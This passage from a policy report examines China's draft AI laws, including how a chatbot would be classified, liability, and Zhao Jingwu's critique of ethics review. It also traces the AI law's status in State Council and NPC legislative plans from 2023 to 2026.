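| Registration | Only if other rules require it | Within 7 working days of receiving notice of the classification |
| Staff | No special post | A safety management unit and a named person in charge |
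| Liability for damage | If the provider failed to meet its duties under the law | Unless the provider proves that it was not at fault |

The chatbot's influence on public opinion is why it is on the list for expert re-review, but that influence alone would not make it critical AI. The criterion for foundation models is the most likely way for it to qualify. The draft gives no figures for the thresholds on computing power, parameters or use, and it is unclear whether a model must exceed all three. A very large model with few users at launch might therefore count as ordinary AI and become critical later. Registration follows the authorities' decision, so it could come after launch, whereas the Model Law requires a permit for a listed product before development begins.

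Suppose the company skipped ethics review. If the chatbot is ordinary AI, the evidence would be in an assessment report in the company's files, and officials would probably see it only if they inspected the company after a complaint. If the chatbot is critical AI, the company would have to report to the authorities after its yearly assessment. The authorities could also carry out random inspections under Article 62 or commission an outside audit.

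The classification would also affect liability. If the chatbot were classed as critical AI and harmed a user, its provider would have to prove that it was not at fault, and a careful ethics review would be useful evidence. If the chatbot were classed as ordinary AI, liability would depend on whether the provider had breached its duties under the AI law, and a missing ethics review probably would not count as a breach.

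Article 77 could reduce the difference between the two classes. It requires developers of general-purpose AI to carry out regular safety assessments and report the results to the authorities. The draft defines general-purpose AI as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields, a definition that fits many large language models. The company might have to report on an ordinary chatbot too, although Article 77 does not mention ethics review.

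### Zhao Jingwu on the weakness of ethics review

The draft depends on ethics review working reasonably well elsewhere, which one of its drafters, Zhao Jingwu, doubts. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025), he argues that review in China is often a formality and has difficulty controlling the ethical risks of AI. He attributes this to uncertainty about the system's purpose, which has left its scope, standards and procedure unclear.

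In Zhao's view, ethics review is based on social norms that are not legally binding, so its result is a moral judgment about whether a project is reasonable. He considers it an open question whether legal liability could stop committees from treating review as a formality. The threat of a large fine might make a company hold a committee meeting and keep the minutes, but it would not necessarily make the members examine the project more carefully. The same limit applies to Article 42 of the scholars' draft.

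Zhao proposes separating general ethics committees from ethics review committees and requiring only organisations working in sensitive fields to have the latter. Article 4 of the 2023 measures already sets much the same limit, but it merges the two bodies by putting the word "review" in brackets in the committee's name. The 2026 measures do not adopt Zhao's distinction either.

He would apply ethics review in three situations: new ways of using AI, projects with significant and abnormal ethical risks, and the work of large technology companies that act as gatekeepers. In the drafters' commentaries in 2024, he and a co-author had called for ethics review at every stage of innovation, from design to commercial use. His later proposal seems more selective about which projects need review, although it still covers the application of finished technology.

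Zhao also wants the authorities to consider the results of both ethics reviews and safety assessments when they decide how to control a risk, which goes beyond Article 42. If an ethics committee warned that the chatbot could manipulate lonely users, for example, officials could require changes or closer monitoring. Companies might respond by pressing their committees to write milder opinions.

### The published comparison of the two drafts

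Wang and four colleagues compare the scholars' draft with the Model Law up to version 2.0. They describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary because of its negative list and national AI authority, and the scholars' draft as more flexible and more favourable to innovation. All five are among the 30 creators that Zhou and colleagues list for Model Law 3.0, so they are not neutral. However, they do not openly favour the Model Law, and they praise the scholars' draft for reducing the burden on companies at an early stage.

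The paper correctly contrasts a permit before development with registration after classification, but it wrongly suggests that compliance duties begin only once the authorities have designated an entity as critical. Article 42 of the scholars' draft requires a safety assessment from every developer and provider before release, unless an exemption applies, and Article 49 preserves any licence that other laws or administrative regulations require.

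On ethics, Wang and colleagues mention the expert committee in the Model Law but none of the corresponding provisions in the scholars' draft. Their comparison therefore gives the impression that only the Model Law provides for a body to give ethical advice, although Article 68 of the scholars' draft also provides for a committee that includes ethicists.

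## The AI law in State Council legislative plans, 2023 to 2026

The Model Law and the scholars' draft are proposals for lawmakers. An official bill would most likely come from the State Council, so the legislative work plan it publishes each May or June is the best public evidence of how close the government is to proposing an AI law.

### How a plan works

A legislative work plan lists the laws and regulations the government intends to work on in a given year. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council agreed to the 2025 plan before its release, according to the State Council's covering notice, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025).

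An annex divides the draft laws into two groups. A numbered list contains the drafts that the State Council intends to submit (拟提请) that year to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the permanent body that passes most Chinese laws. It includes the ministries or agencies writing each draft. An unnumbered paragraph lists the drafts that the State Council is only preparing to submit (预备提请) and gives no drafting bodies or dates.

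The drafting ministry consults other departments and sends its text to the Ministry of Justice, which can return it or try to settle disagreements. After the State Council submits a bill, the Standing Committee normally reviews it three times before a vote, as Feng (2023) explains in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*.

Drafts in preparation have progressed at very different speeds. The State Council was preparing a law on national development planning in 2023 and moved it to the numbered list in 2025, and the NPC had passed it by April 2026. A telecommunications law was in preparation in 2023 and still was in 2026. Drafts on the numbered list can also be delayed. The State Council intended to submit a social assistance law in 2023 but listed it again in 2025.

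### 2023 and 2024: a draft in preparation

The State Council (2023) released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June. The annex, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), has 17 numbered draft laws. The AI law is instead the 25th of 34 drafts in the paragraph that begins 预备提请全国人大常委会审议, "prepare to submit to the NPC Standing Committee for deliberation".

Several news outlets missed the difference. TechNode (2023) wrote that the draft "will be submitted", though it added that there was no specific timeline. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) gave 2023 as the year of submission. Feng expected a draft to be ready for lawmakers by the end of the year and counted the AI law among "more than 50 measures up for review", which matches the two groups combined. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) more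 accurately described the project as "preparing a draft".

The AI law had the same status in the plan of 9 May 2024. Wininger (2024), in *China’s State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, counts 21 bills for submission that year and reports separately that the AI law was among the drafts "prepared to be submitted". In an entry dated 16 April, more than three weeks before the plan came out, Akin Gump had said that the State Council would submit the draft in 2024.

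Some specialists who knew the exact wording were also optimistic. Zheng Zhifeng, who helped write the scholars' draft, quoted the 2023 phrase correctly in his commentary with Yang, Zhang and colleagues, but still concluded that a unified AI law was about to appear.

### 2025: the law leaves the lists

The 2025 plan has 16 drafts for submission and 25 in preparation, and the AI law is in neither group. Its only reference to AI is at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture: 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, "advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI".

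This wording commits the government to much less than listing a draft law by title would. It names no drafting body, and "legislation" could mean a new law, amendments to existing laws or State Council regulations. In the same plan, the State Council promised in similar terms to advance legislation on outbound investment. A year later, its project list included an administrative regulation on that subject, which ranks below a law.

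Work on the AI law may have continued, because the 2025 plan also instructs departments to keep studying projects that it does not list. However, Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), published the day after the plan's 14 May release, observed that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder".

### 2026: "comprehensive legislation" without a listed draft

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both released their 2026 legislative plans on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The translation of the State Council's plan in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 drafts for submission and 28 in preparation, and again none is an AI law.

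In the preface, however, the State Council promises that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated". The word "comprehensive", which is absent from the 2025 sentence, suggests that the government again has a broad AI law in mind. At the same time, the State Council promises better legislation on the narrower subjects of data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains, along with rules for important uses of AI.

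An AI bill could still be introduced without being on either list. The final category in the State Council's plan covers any other project that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council assign, and the legislature's plan has a similar clause.

Two months earlier, on 12 March, Justice Minister He Rong had promised only faster research on AI legislation, though he promised new regulations on airspace management that year, according to Xinhua's *Minister: China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The May plan listed the airspace regulations only as in preparation, so even this firmer promise may take longer to fulfil than the minister indicated.

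At a press conference in late May, Vice-Minister Wu Zeng repeated the commitment to comprehensive AI legislation but gave no date for a draft. The Chinese phrase in CCTV News' *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026) is 加快研究推进 ("speed up research on and advance"). Besides AI, the only science and technology item on Wu's 2026 agenda was the low-altitude economy, the commercial use of drones and other low-flying aircraft.

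### The legislature's own plans

From the start, the NPC Standing Committee was less committed to an AI law than the State Council was. On 7 September 2023, three months after the State Council first listed a draft, the committee published a five-year plan with 130 projects, which NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature, translates in full. Category I contains 79 laws for which conditions are relatively ripe, and Category II contains 51 that need more work. Category III describes broader areas where lawmakers must first study whether legislation is necessary and feasible.

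None of the plan's three categories lists an AI law. A clause at the end of Category I allows the Standing Committee to consider unlisted laws that the Party's decisions require, including laws to advance "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The plan is only a guideline, and the Standing Committee can change its agenda through the yearly plans, but those have not listed an AI law by title either.

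| Year | State Council plan | NPC Standing Committee plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI law in preparation | Five-year plan: no AI law, only a general clause on AI |
| 2024 | AI law in preparation | Yearly plan: AI as a subject for research |
| 2025 | No AI law; general promise of AI legislation | Yearly plan: AI as a subject for research and drafting |
| 2026 | No AI law; promise of "comprehensive legislation" | Yearly plan: AI as a subject for research and drafting |

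The Standing Committee's yearly plans include a group of preparatory projects similar to the State Council's. NPC Observer (2024) describes these as backup projects that will probably become law eventually but are unlikely to be reviewed that year. In 2024, AI ranked below the 23 titled projects in this group, as one of several subjects for research.

In the Standing Committee's 2025 plan, AI again comes at the end of the preparatory group, after the laws listed by title. The bodies concerned are to press ahead with research and drafting, and any review is to be scheduled depending on circumstances (视情安排审议). The 2026 plan repeats this instruction but schedules 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review.

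The Standing Committee's work reports use similar language. In March 2025, lawmakers promised to intensify research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data, according to Cao (2025), in *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields*. A year later, Standing Committee chairman Zhao (2026), in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, listed by subject the laws that the legislature would "formulate" or "revise", and then promised to "strengthen legislative research" on AI.

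Ethics is almost entirely missing from these plans. The State Council's 2023 project list, the published text of its 2025 plan and its 2026 project lists do not mention it. Neither do the five-year plan or the Standing Committee's plans for 2025 and 2026. Ethics is also not among the subjects that the State Council singled out for AI legislation in its 2026 preface, although the ethics review measures for AI had come out less than two months before.

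### One comprehensive law or narrower rules

Most Chinese scholars in the 2024 debate wanted an AI law. In May that year, the editors introducing commentaries by Yang, Zhang and colleagues described faster AI legislation as the mainstream academic view. They said scholars disagreed mainly about the law's aims, structure and detailed rules.

Zhou Hui, who leads the Model Law team, argues that China's existing rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and ethics review rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits what they can cover and how regulators can enforce them. The April 2026 ethics measures still have this weakness, since they rely on other laws for penalties.

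Cheng Ying, who also helped write the scholars' draft, argues for an AI law on economic grounds. Chinese developers mostly train large models on foreign open-source datasets, partly because copyright makes high-quality Chinese material hard to obtain. Cheng wants the law to define when training counts as fair use, divide liability between the makers of foundation models and the companies that build on them, and lighten the duties of small firms. Ministries could not change copyright on their own, because their rules rank below the Copyright Law.

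In a July 2024 speech, Wang Hongyu, who heads the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, made the official case for legislating slowly. According to a summary by Geopolitechs (2024), Wang counted ethics among the challenges of AI but warned against exaggerating the risks, since pursuing safety excessively could hold back the technology and cause China to lose its competitive position. Wang also cited the effect of Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 on the country's car industry.

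Wang proposed using the most flexible instruments first:

- Courts and legislators would interpret existing law to deal with urgent questions, including fair use in model training.
- Local governments or the State Council would receive authority to regulate particular applications, as China has done with connected vehicles.
- Where industry urgently needed new rules, lawmakers would amend existing laws or pass "small, fast, and nimble" ones (小快灵).

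A general AI law would then deal only with basic problems common to the whole field. Wang did not reject such a law, so the dispute is mostly about timing and scope.

The two sides disagree directly on copyright, however. Cheng wants new statutory rules, while Wang would start by interpreting existing law. Interpretation is quicker and easier to correct, but it gives companies less certainty, since they may have to invest in a model before they know how a court will treat its training data.

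Zhang Linghan, who led the scholars' draft, and Wang both cite the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Zhang concludes that China should pass a law with a chapter supporting the industry and exemptions from liability, while Wang concludes that legislators should be careful about regulating. Which of them is right depends on whether a general law would help companies more than it burdened them. The published drafts do not settle this, since both offer support for the industry but also provide for heavy fines.

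Zheng's position is between the two. He supports an AI law but warns that no single law can solve every problem. Other legislation would still be needed for data, computing power and algorithms, and for applications such as self-driving cars. The preface to the State Council's 2026 legislative plan divides the legislative work in much the same way.

Lawmakers have already taken the narrower route of amending an existing law. In October 2025, the Legislative Affairs Commission announced that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law would add one article setting out principles on AI. According to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), the new article would support research and infrastructure, strengthen risk monitoring and "improve AI ethics norms" (完善人工智能伦理规范). The Standing Committee had first reviewed the amendment a month earlier. Zhao lists the revised Cybersecurity Law among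 the achievements of 2025.

This route quickly brought AI ethics into a national bill while no draft AI law was on any list. But a principle about improving norms does not specify when a company should hold an ethics review or who should conduct it, so both still depend on the ministries' review measures.

### Reasons for the delay

In its published 2025 plan, the State Council gave no reason for removing the AI law. Wang's speech, given ten months before the removal, is the fullest official explanation of the cautious approach. In March 2026, Standing Committee member Xu Anbiao told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem that required a balance between regulation and safeguards. That month, He Rong spoke of encouraging innovation while guarding against risks. These are reasons to legislate carefully, but neither official said they were why the draft had disappeared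 from the lists.

Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) attributed the law's uncertain timetable to the complexity of the legal issues. It also reported that a government official had spoken early that year of in-depth research on ethics and safety in fields such as AI. Ethics may therefore have been among the difficult issues, although the official did not link the research to a delay.

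Geopolitechs inferred from Wang's principles that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years, or until mid-2026 to mid-2027 at the earliest, though Wang had given no such estimate. The blog also expected the authorities to rely more on guidelines and standards in the meantime. The May 2026 plan is consistent with the predicted timing, but the blog was only partly right about guidelines and standards, since the ethics measures issued that spring are binding rules.
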